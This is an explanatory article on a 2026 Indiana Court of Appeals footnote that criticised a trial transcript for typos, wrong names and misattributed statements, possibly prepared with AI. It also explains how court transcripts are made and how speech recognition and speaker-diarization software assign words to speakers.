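# The 2026 Indiana Trial Transcript That Attributed Statements to the Wrong People, Apparently Through AI

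## How is the official record of a trial made, and who answers for it?

On 23 July 2026, the Court of Appeals of Indiana noted in a footnote that the official transcript of a drug-death trial attributed a motion, an objection and a closing argument to people who had presumably not made them. Language Log's *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc* (2026) reproduces the footnote. The court inferred from the kinds of error in the transcript that generative AI (a model that produces new text, sound or images) "may have assisted" in preparing it.

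An official transcript is the written account of a court proceeding that a court reporter certifies as accurate and files with the court. The term "court reporter" covers whoever is responsible for making or preparing the transcript, and in many courtrooms that person runs a recording system instead of using a shorthand machine. In Indiana, the court reporter prepares the record "upon which an appeal is made", and the party who appeals bears the cost, according to Indiana Courts' *Court Reporters & Transcript Preparation* (2024).

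Appeals judges decide whether something went wrong at a trial that the law requires them to correct. They hear no witnesses, there is no jury, and they may normally consider only the record on appeal: the transcript, the filings and the exhibits. If a lawyer objected to a question and the trial judge overruled the objection, the appeals court knows this from the transcript. Lawyers and judges cite transcript lines by number. For example, "Tr. Vol. II at 177:15", which appears in the Indiana footnote, refers to line 15 on page 177 of the second volume.

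### The people and their labels

A few people do nearly all the talking at a criminal trial. The judge presides and rules on objections. The prosecutor brings the charge, and courts call the prosecution "the State" because an American state prosecutes in its own name. The defendant sits with a defence lawyer. Appeals courts often use the defendant's surname for both of them, so an objection "by Williams", the defendant in the Indiana case, would normally be one his lawyer made. Witnesses answer questions from both sides. The bailiff keeps order, looks after the jury and tells everyone when to rise, but takes no part in the argument.

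Indiana prescribes most of the speaker labels in a transcript, which are the names or roles in front of each passage. Under Indiana Courts' *Appendix A. Standards for Preparation of Electronic Transcripts*, each speaker is first identified by full name. After that, the judge is labeled THE COURT, a witness THE WITNESS, the defendant THE DEFENDANT, and a lawyer MR. or MS. with a surname. During testimony, the labels are just Q and A. No label shows which side a lawyer is on, so readers have to remember which lawyers represent the State.

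The list has no entry for a bailiff, who seldom needs one because court reporters must reduce the call to order and the swearing of witnesses to short notes in parentheses, such as "(The Witness is Sworn)". They must transcribe nearly everything else as spoken, including bad grammar, false starts and remarks that the judge has ordered struck. Where nobody could make out the words, the court reporter may write "inaudible". The standards provide no similar notation for words that the court reporter can hear clearly but cannot attribute to a speaker.

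### Stenography, voice writing and recording

A stenographer sits in the courtroom at a machine with roughly two dozen keys and presses several at once, so that one stroke stands for a syllable, a word or a stock phrase. Software looks up the strokes in the stenographer's own dictionary and converts them into English. The stenographer also has a stroke for the judge and one for each lawyer, and enters the appropriate one whenever the speaker changes. Because the stenographer labels speakers as they talk, they can see who has stood up and can interrupt to ask who is talking. The National Court Reporters Association (NCRA), the stenographers' professional body, warns lawyers in a booklet that they may appear in the transcript as an unidentified speaker if the stenographer does not know who they are.

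Voice writers also work in the courtroom. A voice writer quietly repeats everything anyone says into a mask or shielded microphone, adding punctuation and a cue for each new speaker. Speech recognition software turns this dictation into text. The voice writer chooses the speaker labels, has the same view as a stenographer, and can ask the same questions.

When a court records a trial digitally, the court reporter or another member of staff runs the recorder. If somebody appeals, someone later types the transcript from the audio and labels the speakers. That person may be the same court reporter, who may not remember the hearing, or an outside transcriber who knows the speakers only by their voices. A transcriber can replay a difficult passage, which a stenographer with no recording cannot do, but can no longer ask anyone to repeat a name.

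Separate microphones are one of two aids that make up for some of what the transcriber cannot see. Indiana Courts' *TR 74 Recording Equipment Guidance* (2024) advises courts to record on several channels to isolate the voices, and gives a layout of four: the bench and jury, the witness, the defendant, and the plaintiff (the State, in a criminal trial). If a voice is loudest on the defendant's channel, the transcriber has good reason to attribute the words to the defence lawyer. But the layout gives the bailiff no channel, and a lawyer who walks over to address the jury is talking towards microphones that share a channel with the judge's.

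The other aid is a log. In Texas, *Rule 13.2. Additional Duties of Court Recorder* requires whoever runs the recorder to write down each speaker's name and the time of each event. Amy Shankleton-Novess, whose firm records and transcribes proceedings, says its electronic reporters note proper names, unusual terms and dollar amounts for the transcriber. Indiana's transcript standards mention log notes only in passing, as a place where a witness's gesture might be described.

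*Transcript of Pre-trial Preliminary Hearing* (2023), from an unrelated case in Marion County, Indiana, shows what happens when these aids are not enough. Its second line, "Please be seated", is labeled with a pair of question marks, apparently because the transcriber could not identify the voice. A few lines later the label is "MS", initials that fit both the judge and one of the prosecutors, though the words that follow sound like a judge's. The question marks at least show that the speaker was not identified, but a reader could not tell from the label alone that a name was wrong.

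The National Center for State Courts concluded in *Making the Record* (2013) that digital recording can be an effective way to capture and produce the court record if administrators and judges set up and manage a comprehensive programme around it.

### What Indiana does

Indiana's trial courts have long relied on audio recordings. They "use primarily audio digital equipment", according to *Indiana Court Reporting Pilot Project Underway* (2012), an article in the state judiciary's magazine, *Indiana Court Times*. Court reporters employed by the county type a transcript when someone requests one.

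Since January 2024, Indiana Courts' *Rule 74. Recording Proceedings; Transcripts; Audio Recordings* has also required judges to have every hearing and trial audio-recorded, whatever kind of case it is. The Indiana Lawyer's *'Blindsided'* reported that an earlier proposal had alarmed stenographers, who understood it as a ban on their work. The current rule lets them continue as long as an audio recording is made too. So an Indiana trial whose appeal was decided in 2026 was almost certainly recorded, though a stenographer may also have taken notes.

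Indiana has also tried doing without transcripts. In a pilot that began in 2012, three trial courts sent the appeals court audio and video recordings instead, and lawyers cited times on the recording rather than page and line numbers. Indiana Court Times noted that Kentucky was then the only state that worked this way statewide. Judges who watch the recording can see who is speaking, so nobody has to label the speakers.

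### Where speech recognition comes in

Voice writers have used speech recognition for years, but in easier conditions. The software processes one familiar voice, close to the microphone, and the voice writer dictates the speaker labels. In the newer practice, the software drafts a transcript from the courtroom recording itself, which has everyone's voices on it, and a person corrects the draft while listening to the audio. The software also has to divide the recording by voice, a separate task called diarization, and either software or a person has to match the voices to names. The speaker labels in the draft are guesses until a person checks them.

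Courts want this mainly because transcripts are slow. In 2010 parties filed transcripts in 2,276 Indiana appeals, and an average of 151 days passed between the notice of appeal and the filing of the briefs and transcript, according to Indiana Court Times. The longest wait was 229 days. In 2016 the state cut the time allowed for preparing a transcript from 90 days to 45. Under Indiana Courts' *Rule 11. Duties Of Court Reporter*, a court reporter who needs longer must ask the appeals court for an extension. If the transcript is late, the appellant has seven days to seek an order compelling the reporter to file it, or risks losing the appeal.

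Even a punctual transcript can arrive too late for an appeal against a temporary mental health commitment. Chief Justice Loretta Rush explained in a 2024 order that most of these appeals are dismissed because the courts cannot decide them within 90 days, by which time the question is moot. The Indiana Lawyer's *Marion Co. Mental Health Appeals Pilot Project to begin in September* quotes her as writing that advances in speech recognition might solve this. The resulting pilot went live in Marion County on 1 September 2024. According to the Indiana Court Times (2025), software turns the hearing into text, and staff run that text through an AI system from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to produce a transcript fit for an appeal within minutes.

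The first seven cases took an average of 30.85 days from notice of appeal to the appeals court's opinion, compared with 143.3 days for the county's mental health appeals in 2023. This is a small sample, and the figures measure speed, not accuracy. The pilot also put the entire appeal on a fast schedule, so the software doesn't account for all of the gain. The Indiana Supreme Court's *Order Extending the Marion County Expedited Mental Health Appeals Pilot Project* (2026) continued the pilot past its original two years, which is understandable given the size of the gain.

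The pilot covers only commitment cases, so it did not cover a criminal appeal like Williams's. Luke Britt, the Marion Superior Court's legal counsel, told Mitzi S. Morris of the Indiana Capital Chronicle in 2026 that court staff use AI more generally to prepare transcripts.

In 2011 Indiana's court reporters collected about $1,862,000 in transcript fees, at $2.50 to $7.50 a page depending on the county. More than half of that was public money spent on transcripts for people who could not afford their own. North Dakota's court administrator, Sally Holewa, proposed to stop paying court reporters by the page, record every proceeding from January 2026 and allow speech recognition to produce the transcripts. Government Technology reported that critics said this put accuracy and privacy at risk.

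Court reporters are also scarce. The number of qualified stenographers in the United States was already falling in the 2000s, while training programmes closed and enrolment dropped. Indiana does not license court reporters, and The Indiana Lawyer found that their number was unknown, so nobody can say precisely how large the state's shortage is. The NCRA does not accept software as the solution. In February 2026 its board adopted the position that AI and speech recognition can help as supplements but cannot create and preserve the record as well as a trained, certified person can (The JCR, *NCRA Board of Directors adopts new AI position statement*, 2026). The association's members have their livelihoods at stake in that judgement, which is a reason to seek error figures before accepting or dismissing it.

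### What the signature means

A court reporter certifies a transcript by signing a statement that it is true and accurate. Indiana Courts' *Rule 28. Preparation Of Transcript By Court Reporter*, in the text that took effect on 1 July 2026, requires the court reporter to certify that the transcript "is correct" and to sign on the last page of the last volume. The Williams transcript must have been filed under the previous text, but since 2020 Rule 11 had already required court reporters to "prepare, certify and file" the transcript.

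Indiana's rule does not specify what the court reporter should compare the transcript with. Certificates used in Ohio and Missouri are more specific. On the Ohio Third District Court of Appeals' *Certificate (Complete transcript)* (2018), the court reporter declares that they transcribed the proceedings and were "personally present in the courtroom" throughout. When a Missouri court has recorded the case electronically, the transcriber certifies a "true and accurate reproduction of the recording" under the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Certification of Transcript* (1978), and the trial court settles any dispute. An Ohio court reporter can vouch for a speaker label because they watched the person speak, while the Missouri transcriber vouches only that the transcript matches the audio. Missouri's certification is weaker in one way, but it is easier for someone else to check.

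In Indiana, the court reporter who certifies a transcript need not have typed it. Rule 11 lets the reporter hire outside transcribers or transcription services for all or part of the work, but the reporter must still sign the certificate. The appeals court's footnote cites page 220 of one volume of the Williams transcript and page 228 of the next. Since Indiana numbers each volume from page one, the transcript had at least 448 pages. Checking the speaker labels properly would mean reading all of them while listening to the recording.

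The trial judge is also indirectly responsible for the record. Administrative Rule 10(A), which Indiana Courts quote in their recording guidance, makes each judge "administratively responsible for the integrity of the judicial records of the court" and requires procedures to guard against false entries and unauthorised changes. But neither Rule 11 nor Rule 28 requires the judge to read a transcript before it goes to the appeals court.

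## What did the Indiana appeals court find wrong with the transcript?

The appeals judges may have been the first judges to read the Williams transcript, and they called it "far from the best". Their footnote cites eleven passages. Four contain typos that change the meaning, four get a name wrong, and three are attributed to someone who did not say them.

### The case

The defendant in *Williams v. State* sold drugs to another man, who overdosed and died, according to 404 Media's article *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says*. *Can AI Be Trusted To Do Anything Right?*, a post on the legal blog Simple Justice, gives the sentence as 40 years in prison. The charge was probably dealing in a controlled substance resulting in death, which carries a maximum of 40 years in Indiana for the more dangerous drugs. However, a judge can also reach 40 years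 by adding together the sentences for several counts.

Simple Justice and Language Log quote the footnote at length, but neither gives the case number, Williams's grounds of appeal or the result. According to Simple Justice, the judges did not think the errors were bad enough to impede their review. That judgment applies only to this appeal, because an appeals court reviews only what the appellant complains about. Another defendant with the same transcript might have fared worse. If Williams challenged only the length of his sentence, the judges could have decided the appeal without knowing who objected on page 177. If he challenged the evidence that the objection was meant to keep out, they would have needed to know who objected and why.

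The case is easy to confuse with *Williams v. Kirch* (Vaidik, 2025), an appeal by a different Williams that the same court decided less than a year earlier. That opinion upheld a small-claims judgment against Kurt Williams. It also reminded lawyers and people representing themselves that generative AI can invent legal citations, but the case had nothing to do with transcripts.

### Which judge wrote the footnote

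404 Media names Judge Paul Felix as the author. *The Attribution Error an Indiana Judge Flagged* (2026), a blog post by Prevail, which sells transcription, also names Felix, but it relies on 404 Media for part of its account, so the two may not be independent. Language Log names Judge Jeffrey L. Marchal instead.

Felix almost certainly wrote the Williams opinion. He sits on the Court of Appeals, and thirteen days before the Williams decision he wrote the court's opinion in a double murder case, *Christain Z. Wall v. State of Indiana* (Felix, 2026). Marchal is a trial judge. *Jessika Aarius Terrell v. State of Indiana* (Vaidik, 2026), which reviewed a resentencing that August, lists Marchal in its caption as the judge in the Marion Superior Court. The first page of an Indiana appeals opinion names the trial judge, with the title "The Honorable", a few lines above the judge who wrote the opinion,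 so someone skimming the page could easily pick up the wrong name.

If that is how Marchal's name got into the story, he was the trial judge in Williams's case, and the transcript came from the Marion Superior Court in Indianapolis. That court's legal counsel has said that its staff use AI to prepare transcripts. The connection makes the appeals court's suspicion more plausible, but it depends on a guess about how Language Log got the name, and it doesn't show how this transcript was prepared.

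### Typos and wrong names

Felix begins the footnote by conceding that trial records "are rarely if ever perfect", citing *Ben-Yisrayl v. State*, a 2001 decision of the Indiana Supreme Court. He then says that the transcript's typos are "numerous" and change the meaning of testimony, questions or objections. He gives four examples, three from the second volume of the transcript and one from the third. He introduces them with "e.g.", so there were others.

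He does not quote any of the typos, so it is hard to judge how bad they were. A dropped "not" in a witness's answer would reverse the testimony, while a wrong word in a lawyer's question might change its meaning on paper but still leave it clear to every reader what the lawyer had asked. The judges must have spotted these typos because something about the sentence looked wrong, either on its own or in context. A typo that left a sensible sentence with a different meaning would have been much harder for them to spot.

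The transcript got the names of both witnesses and trial lawyers wrong. Felix cites one place in the second volume and three between pages 142 and 162 of the third. He does not explain whether the transcript misspelled the names or substituted other people's. The difference could matter for the lawyers, since a wrong surname in a speaker label would credit the passage to the wrong person. If the wrong names appeared only in what people said, the speaker labels could still have been correct.

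### The three misattributions

The first misattribution spans pages 107 and 108 of the second volume, where the transcript attributes a motion to the trial court. A motion is a request for the judge to do something, such as exclude evidence or declare a mistrial. Judges rule on motions rather than make them, so the appeals judges could tell that the label was wrong without knowing anything else about the trial. They still had to work out which side had made the motion, and Felix writes that it was "presumably" the State.

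On page 177 of the same volume, the transcript attributes an objection to the bailiff. This label cannot be right either, and Felix writes that the objection was "presumably" Williams's, which in practice means his lawyer's.

The third misattribution is at the top of page 228 of the third volume, where the transcript attributes the State's closing argument to the trial court, as if the judge had told the jury why the prosecution should win. Felix does not write "presumably" here. The speaker is usually obvious in a closing argument, since a prosecutor sums up the evidence of guilt and asks for a conviction, whereas a motion or an objection may be only a few words long and could come from either side.

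A speaker label applies to everything until the next label, so one wrong label at the start of a closing argument could misattribute many pages of speech. Because Felix cites only the first line of the page, the footnote doesn't show whether the whole argument appeared under the judge's name or only its first few lines.

The two uses of "presumably" also suggest how the judges found the errors. If they had listened to the recording, they would probably have known who made the objection. It seems more likely that they read the transcript, noticed a speaker doing something that a person in that role doesn't do, and inferred the real speaker from the context. Reading this way, they would easily notice a bailiff objecting, but they would be much less likely to notice a swap between two lawyers on the same side, or between two people who were both answering questions, because the result would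 read like an ordinary trial. The eleven citations therefore cover only what the judges noticed and thought worth mentioning, and the transcript may contain more errors.

Eight of the eleven citations are to typos and incorrect names, so Prevail's post is wrong, or at least badly incomplete, in claiming that the errors "weren't about what was said" but about who said it. Prevail may have concentrated on the other three because it sells a service in which people check the speaker labels.

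### What the court inferred about AI

After listing the errors, Felix writes that "it appears that generative artificial intelligence may have assisted" in preparing the transcript. The judges were tentative and suggested only that AI had assisted. The one basis Felix gives is "the types of errors reviewed". He names no software and mentions neither an admission by the court reporter nor any inquiry into how the reporter worked. Language Log agrees that software was probably responsible but objects to the word "generative".

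Felix had been more confident about AI the previous September, in *Cingel v. Ferreri*, which the law firm Ropes & Gray lists under his name in its tracker of court statements on AI. Cingel, who represented herself, filed a brief citing legal authority that did not exist. According to the extract in Case Clips (2025), which the Indiana Office of Court Services publishes, the court thought it "likely" that she had used generative AI to draft all or part of the brief. The stronger word makes sense because chatbots are known to invent citations, and a person writing a brief without one rarely makes up a case by accident. Typos and misspelled names are weaker evidence of AI because they also appear in transcripts typed by people. The misattributions are harder to explain as typing errors, but a careless person working from a recording could make those too.

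The consequences also differed. In *Cingel* the court found that the errors in the brief had "substantially impeded" its review and held that Cingel had waived her claims, meaning she had lost the right to have the court consider them. It added that the claims had no merit anyway. Cingel was responsible for her own brief, whereas Williams had no hand in preparing the transcript, so penalising him for its errors in the same way would have been unfair. Accounts differ on how much the transcript errors hindered the judges. Prevail writes that they complicated the review without derailing it, while Simple Justice reports only that they did not impede it. Neither quotes the court on this point, but both agree that the judges were able to decide the appeal.

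Felix ends the footnote by acknowledging that AI "can improve efficiency and be a productive tool for many professionals", but writes that the people who use it must proofread the result and make sure it is accurate. Simple Justice complained that the court had "extolled" AI's virtues when it should have condemned its use. That criticism seems too strong, since the court followed half a sentence of praise with a warning. It would also have been odd for an Indiana appeals court to condemn AI transcripts in general in 2026, when the state's judiciary was running a pilot that depended on them. The Indiana Supreme Court gave the pilot its own entry in a report on the judiciary's work.

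Felix apparently also addressed the court reporter's duty more directly. Prevail, citing 404 Media, quotes him as writing that the court relies on transcripts being "true and accurate representations of the transcribed proceedings". Neither Simple Justice nor Language Log includes this sentence, but it may come from the text both omit between the list of errors and the inference about AI. It fits the rest of the footnote, though the wording is second-hand.

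### What weight the footnote carries

The court issued *Williams* as a memorandum decision, the form Indiana's appeals judges use when they think a case matters mainly to the parties. Under the state's Appellate Rule 65, they publish an opinion if it establishes, changes or clarifies a rule of law, if it criticises existing law, or if the case raises an issue of unique interest or substantial public importance. Most appeals meet none of these criteria. The Indiana Judicial Branch's website explains "Memorandum Decision" and "Not for publication" together. The second name is a little misleading because anyone can read these decisions online.

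A memorandum decision binds the parties but is not precedent, so later courts need not follow it. Since 2023, Indiana has let lawyers cite new memorandum decisions for any persuasive value, so a lawyer with a suspicious transcript could show another judge the *Williams* footnote. The court can also reclassify a memorandum decision as one for publication, which would make *Williams* precedent. Even then, the passage on AI would probably not bind other judges, because they are bound only by the reasoning a court needed to reach its result, and this court did not need to determine how the transcript was made to decide the appeal.

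404 Media wrote that the judge had "put court reporters everywhere on notice". Court reporters would be wise to read the footnote that way, but it creates no new legal duty for them. The quoted text also doesn't order the court reporter in this case to explain the errors, file a corrected transcript, or do anything else.

### How the footnote became known, and what happened next

Footnotes in memorandum decisions normally get little attention, but Robert Freund, a lawyer, spotted this one and posted about it on X. 404 Media then wrote its article, and by 25 July, two days after the decision, Language Log had published its own post crediting both.

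404 Media's headline turns the court's suspicion into a finding by reporting that the judge "says" a court reporter submitted "AI-generated errors". The line below it is closer to the original, describing the errors as "likely made by AI transcription services". But "likely" is still firmer than the court's "may have", and the quoted footnote refers to generative AI without mentioning transcription services.

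Williams's next step would have been to file a petition to transfer, which asks the Indiana Supreme Court to take the case. His case is not among the 16 petitions, all denied, in the court's *Indiana Appellate Transfer Action* (2026) for the week ending 21 August. That is very weak evidence that he didn't file one, because the justices ruled on those petitions on 20 August, only four weeks after the Williams decision, and he had 45 days to file. The most recent appeals decision on the list was already ten weeks old. The Williams decision was a memorandum decision, which is an ordinary form, as were 14 of the 16 cases on the list.

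As far as is publicly known, neither the court reporter nor the trial court has replied, and no corrected transcript has been released. Prevail wrote that it was not yet clear what would happen to the court reporter, whom the quoted parts of the footnote do not name. A reply from the court reporter could settle whether software drafted the transcript, which the judges could only guess at, and identify the program.

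## How does transcription software decide who is speaking?

Most transcription software uses one program for speech recognition and another for diarization, which divides the recording by voice. It then matches the words to the voices and produces a draft with labels such as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". Finally, a person or another program replaces these labels with names or roles such as THE COURT, a step called speaker identification. A misattribution can start at any of these steps, and the finished transcript may look the same regardless of which step caused it.

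A few models do all of this on their own. But *DiarizationLM*, a Google paper by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), reports that most commercial systems keep recognition and diarization separate, partly because a combined model usually gets more of the words wrong.

### From sound to words

Speech recognition software splits the recording into very short frames, typically a hundred a second, and measures how much energy each frame has at different pitches. A neural network trained on transcribed speech then estimates the probability of each possible next word from the sound and the words so far. Because the network uses the earlier words, the output tends to read like ordinary English even where it is wrong. If a witness says "the pills weren't his" and the end of "weren't" is faint, the software may well produce "the pills were his".

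The software also has to give each word a start and an end time, because only timing connects the words to the voices. These times are less reliable than the words. As Wang and colleagues explain, engineers usually train modern recognisers without the true time of each word, so the software must infer the times from the network's probabilities. An error of three tenths of a second doesn't change the words, but it can cause the software to attribute one of them to the next speaker.

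Speech recognition has to disregard differences between voices, since "objection" should be transcribed the same way whoever says it, but diarization, the step that works out who is speaking, depends on those differences. DiariZen, a leading open-source diarization program, combines the outputs of 25 layers of a large speech network, using weights set in training. *DiariZen Explained* (Raghav, 2026) reports that the early layers and the last one got the largest weights, while most of the middle ones, which seem to carry the content of speech, got negative weights. So a program like this relies almost entirely on the voice and can't use the meaning of the words to recognize that an objection is unlikely to have come from a bailiff.

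### Cutting the recording into stretches

*Multi-Input Multi-Output Target-Speaker Voice Activity Detection* (2024) describes the traditional sequence, which starts with a detector that separates speech from silence and noise. A second component cuts the speech into short stretches, either of equal length or at the points where the voice seems to change. The later steps normally treat each stretch as containing only one speaker, so if the software misses a change of speaker, they process two people's speech as if it came from one person.

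DiariZen uses a single neural network to detect speech and cut it into segments. It processes the recording in 16-second windows, each starting 1.6 seconds after the last, so up to ten windows cover any moment. About fifty times per second of audio, the network picks one of eleven options: silence, one of up to four speakers, or one of the six pairs that four speakers can form. It therefore cannot label three people as talking at once. The software averages the overlapping windows and smooths the result over about a fifth of a second to remove blips.

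Smoothing of this kind is sensible because most very short sounds in a recording are coughs or bumps, but a one-word objection is also very short. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, Liu, Wang and Shi (2026) ran a diarization program on recordings of American city council meetings and discarded every segment shorter than half a second as probable noise or crosstalk. This did little harm because they were measuring how long members of the public speak, but in a trial transcript the same setting could remove the only evidence of who objected.

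### Comparing voices

The software next turns each stretch into a voice embedding, a list of numbers (256 in DiariZen) that describes the voice. The numbers are useful only together, and no single one stands for pitch or accent. The network that produces the list was trained on recordings of many known speakers to give similar lists for the same person and dissimilar ones for different people.

Overlapping speech distorts an embedding, so DiariZen leaves out the moments when two people are talking at once. If too little speech is left, it falls back on the overlapping speech. *VBx for End-to-End Neural and Clustering-based Diarization* (2025) describes the same fallback for a speaker who is only heard while someone else is talking. That speaker's embedding then partly describes the other person's voice.

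The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity. For embeddings *a* and *b* it is

(*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|),

where *a* · *b* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |*a*| is the length of *a* if one draws it as an arrow. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. With lists of only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, whereas (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) have a similarity of 0.6.

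### Grouping, and the threshold

A common way to group the stretches of speech is to start with each one in its own group, then repeatedly merge the two most similar groups until no two are similar enough to meet a threshold that an engineer chose in advance. This threshold largely determines how many speakers the software finds.

Suppose two embeddings of the judge's voice, one from when she faces the microphone and one from when she looks down at some papers, have a similarity of 0.55, while those of two lawyers who happen to sound alike have a similarity of 0.48. With a threshold of 0.60, the software splits the judge into two speakers, and with a threshold of 0.45, it merges the lawyers into one. A threshold of 0.50 gets both right. But if the judge's two embeddings had a similarity of 0.45, below the lawyers' 0.48, no threshold would get both right.

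Such variation within one voice is common. Chen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *From Who Said What to Who They Are*, studied recordings of nurses and therapists visiting patients at home and found that a person who moves relative to the microphone can sound different enough for the software to label them as a new speaker. They also note that many programs need a maximum number of speakers to be set. The software may split one person into two if that number is too high, or merge two people into one if it is too low. A court reporter could in principle count everyone who spoke at a trial, but would have to include every witness and perhaps the jurors who answered questions during selection.

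Programs compare voices in different ways. *Microsoft Speaker Diarization System for the VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge 2020* (2020) describes one that takes an embedding every 80 milliseconds and merges neighbours until their cosine similarity falls below a threshold. DiariZen compares embeddings with a statistical score of how likely they are to come from the same person, stops merging at a threshold of 0.6, and then adjusts the groups in up to twenty more rounds.

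DiariZen also has to group voices across its own windows, because the network numbers the speakers from scratch in each one. "Speaker 1" may be the judge in one window and a witness in another, so the grouping step matches voices across windows to give each speaker one number for the whole recording.

### Matching the words and naming the groups

At this point the software has a list of words and a list of voices, both with timings. According to Wang and colleagues, it typically assigns each word to the speaker whose speech overlaps it longest. If no one's speech overlaps the word, the software assigns it to whoever spoke nearest in time.

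For example, suppose a lawyer starts speaking at 10.00 seconds and the first word lasts until 10.40, but the diarization program puts the change of speaker at 10.25. The word overlaps the previous speaker by 0.25 seconds and the lawyer by 0.15, so the software assigns it to the previous speaker. This kind of error usually misattributes only a word or two at the start or end of a speech, but that can be the whole speech if someone says only one word.

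The rule always assigns a speaker, even to a word in a stretch of the recording that the diarization program discarded. Chen and colleagues use a more cautious method, in which their software marks such words as coming from an unknown speaker and runs the recogniser again to check that the words are really there. Indiana's transcript standards have no label for unknown speakers, so someone would have to replace it with a name before filing the transcript.

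Overlapping speech also makes it harder to match words to speakers, because recognisers often transcribe only one of two people talking at once. pyannoteAI, the company behind the widely used pyannote programs, added an "exclusive" mode to its free model, as described in *Community-1*. This mode marks only one speaker as active at a time, choosing the one whose words the recogniser most likely transcribed. That makes matching much simpler, but it leaves one person out of the timeline whenever two people talk over each other.

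The labels are still anonymous. When Raghav ran DiariZen on 30 seconds of a meeting, it sorted 13 stretches of speech under four labels, SPEAKER_00 to SPEAKER_03. Someone can then play a sample from each group and type in the speaker's name. If the software applies that name to the whole group, one mistake can misattribute every statement in it.

Software can also compare the voices with recordings of known people. Tumminia, Kuznecov and colleagues (2021), in *Diarization of Legal Proceedings*, did this for United States Supreme Court judges, using a library of reference clips. A trial court could keep such a library for its judges and bailiffs, who are there every week, but it would help much less with a witness who testifies only once.

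### Networks that skip the grouping

Since 2019, researchers have also trained single neural networks to map audio directly to speakers. *End-to-End Neural Speaker Diarization with Permutation-Free Objectives* (Fujita, Kanda and colleagues, 2019) describes a network with one output per speaker. Each output gives the probability that its speaker is talking at a given moment. Two outputs can be high at once, so overlapping speech needs no special treatment.

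Training such a network raises an awkward problem. Suppose the person who annotated a training clip called the judge speaker 1 and the prosecutor speaker 2, while the network's first output follows the prosecutor and its second the judge. The network has divided the clip perfectly, yet a comparison in the given order would count it as wrong at almost every moment. The numbering was arbitrary, and nothing in the sound could have revealed it. So the training procedure compares the network's output with the annotation in every possible order and counts only the smallest error:

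loss = minimum over all orders π of error(labels in order π, output).

With two speakers there are two orders to try, and with four there are 24.

Sortformer, a family of models from the chip maker NVIDIA, instead numbers speakers in the order they first speak. Park, Medennikov and colleagues (2024), in *Sortformer*, chose this order mainly because it makes the model easier to connect to a speech recogniser. The network doesn't always get the order right, particularly with more speakers, so they let developers combine the two losses in a weighted sum. *Efficient Conversational Multi-Talker ASR with Predicted Speaker-Agnostic Activity Streams* (2026) gives another reason to combine them. With the minimum alone, its model could lower its error while leaving one of its two outputs permanently empty.

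A network of this kind has a fixed number of outputs, which is four in Sortformer. *Streaming Sortformer* (Medennikov, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for live use that stores a little sound from each earlier speaker so that it can recognise them when they speak again. The researchers tested it on recordings with five or more people and concluded that it follows the four most dominant speakers. They also used a clean-up step that can remove short stretches of speech.

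A trial can easily have more than four speakers. *Slots Are Not Speakers* (Menon, Nethil and Manohar, 2026) examines how the model handles such recordings. The model still detects speech well, but when someone falls silent, it can give their output, or "slot", to the next person who talks. On a company's earnings call with 13 speakers, one slot carried five different people for over 68 minutes. In four Indian Supreme Court hearings with between 5 and 23 speakers, the model reported four speakers every time. The transcript merges people without any error message.

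Their remedy is a second program that keeps an embedding for every voice so far. It starts a new stretch within a slot when the cosine similarity to the current voice drops below 0.40, and links a stretch to a known voice if the similarity is at least 0.60. In the three longer hearings, it recovered 20 of 23, 14 of 16 and 10 of 14 speakers. But it creates a new speaker only after 15 seconds of speech or more than ten stretches. Anyone who meets neither threshold stays under the slot's existing label. This keeps stray noises from being counted as speakers, but it can also mislabel people who speak only briefly, such as bailiffs.

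In September 2026 NVIDIA announced Nemotron 3 Diarization, which supports up to eight speakers. Menon and colleagues ran it on the same hearings, and it reported eight speakers in each. pyannote and DiariZen avoid the limit by running a network on short windows of audio and then grouping the voices across the whole recording. They need the complete file, but an appeal transcript doesn't have to be ready during the trial, so a court has little reason to use a live model for one. A vendor that already runs a live model for captions might still use it for the transcript.

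None of the families is best at everything. *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (2025) ranked pyannoteAI's commercial model first overall among five systems, with DiariZen close behind, while *Sommelier* (2026) found Sortformer better than an older pyannote model at short remarks and rapid exchanges. Objections are short and come in rapid exchanges, so a model that does well on average in long recordings is not necessarily the best choice for a trial.

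### Using the words to correct the voices

A person reading a draft transcript that attributed an objection to the bailiff would correct it without listening to the recording. Developers now use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to make similar corrections. Wang and colleagues give a model the draft with its speaker numbers and have it move misplaced words to the right speaker. If the draft puts "how" at the end of one person's greeting and "are you?" at the start of the other's reply, the wording alone shows that one person said all three words.

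A language model asked to fix the speaker labels may also change the words, which in a trial would mean changing testimony. Wang and colleagues therefore copy only the corrected speaker numbers back onto the recogniser's original text. Software without that safeguard would be producing new text. According to Language Log, recognition and diarization use models technically similar to chatbots but don't really use them to generate anything. That fairly describes the earlier steps, but it fits less well once a chatbot rewrites the draft.

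What people say can also suggest their roles. In Wang and colleagues' example, a chatbot labeled one speaker the doctor and the other the patient because one asked about symptoms and the other described them. Chen and colleagues tried this on real home visits, where a language model correctly identified the speakers as a physical therapist, a patient and the patient's son. It also identified two supposed speakers as the same person, whose voice had changed during the visit. Merging such duplicates more than halved the amount of speech attributed to the wrong speaker.

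Liu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classify speakers directly from audio. They gave it short clips of each speaker in the council meetings, with five seconds of audio on either side so that a clip might include the chair calling on someone from the public. In a trial, a judge saying "your witness, Mr. Smith" would be an equally useful clue.

The words are a poor guide to who is speaking when several people could plausibly have said them. When Chen and colleagues let the language model alone decide every doubtful stretch, slightly more speech was attributed to the wrong speaker. They got better results when they counted the model's answer as one of three votes, and only when its confidence was very high. In business meetings, the smaller language models had trouble telling apart people with the same job. They would probably have the same trouble with two prosecutors at the same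 table.

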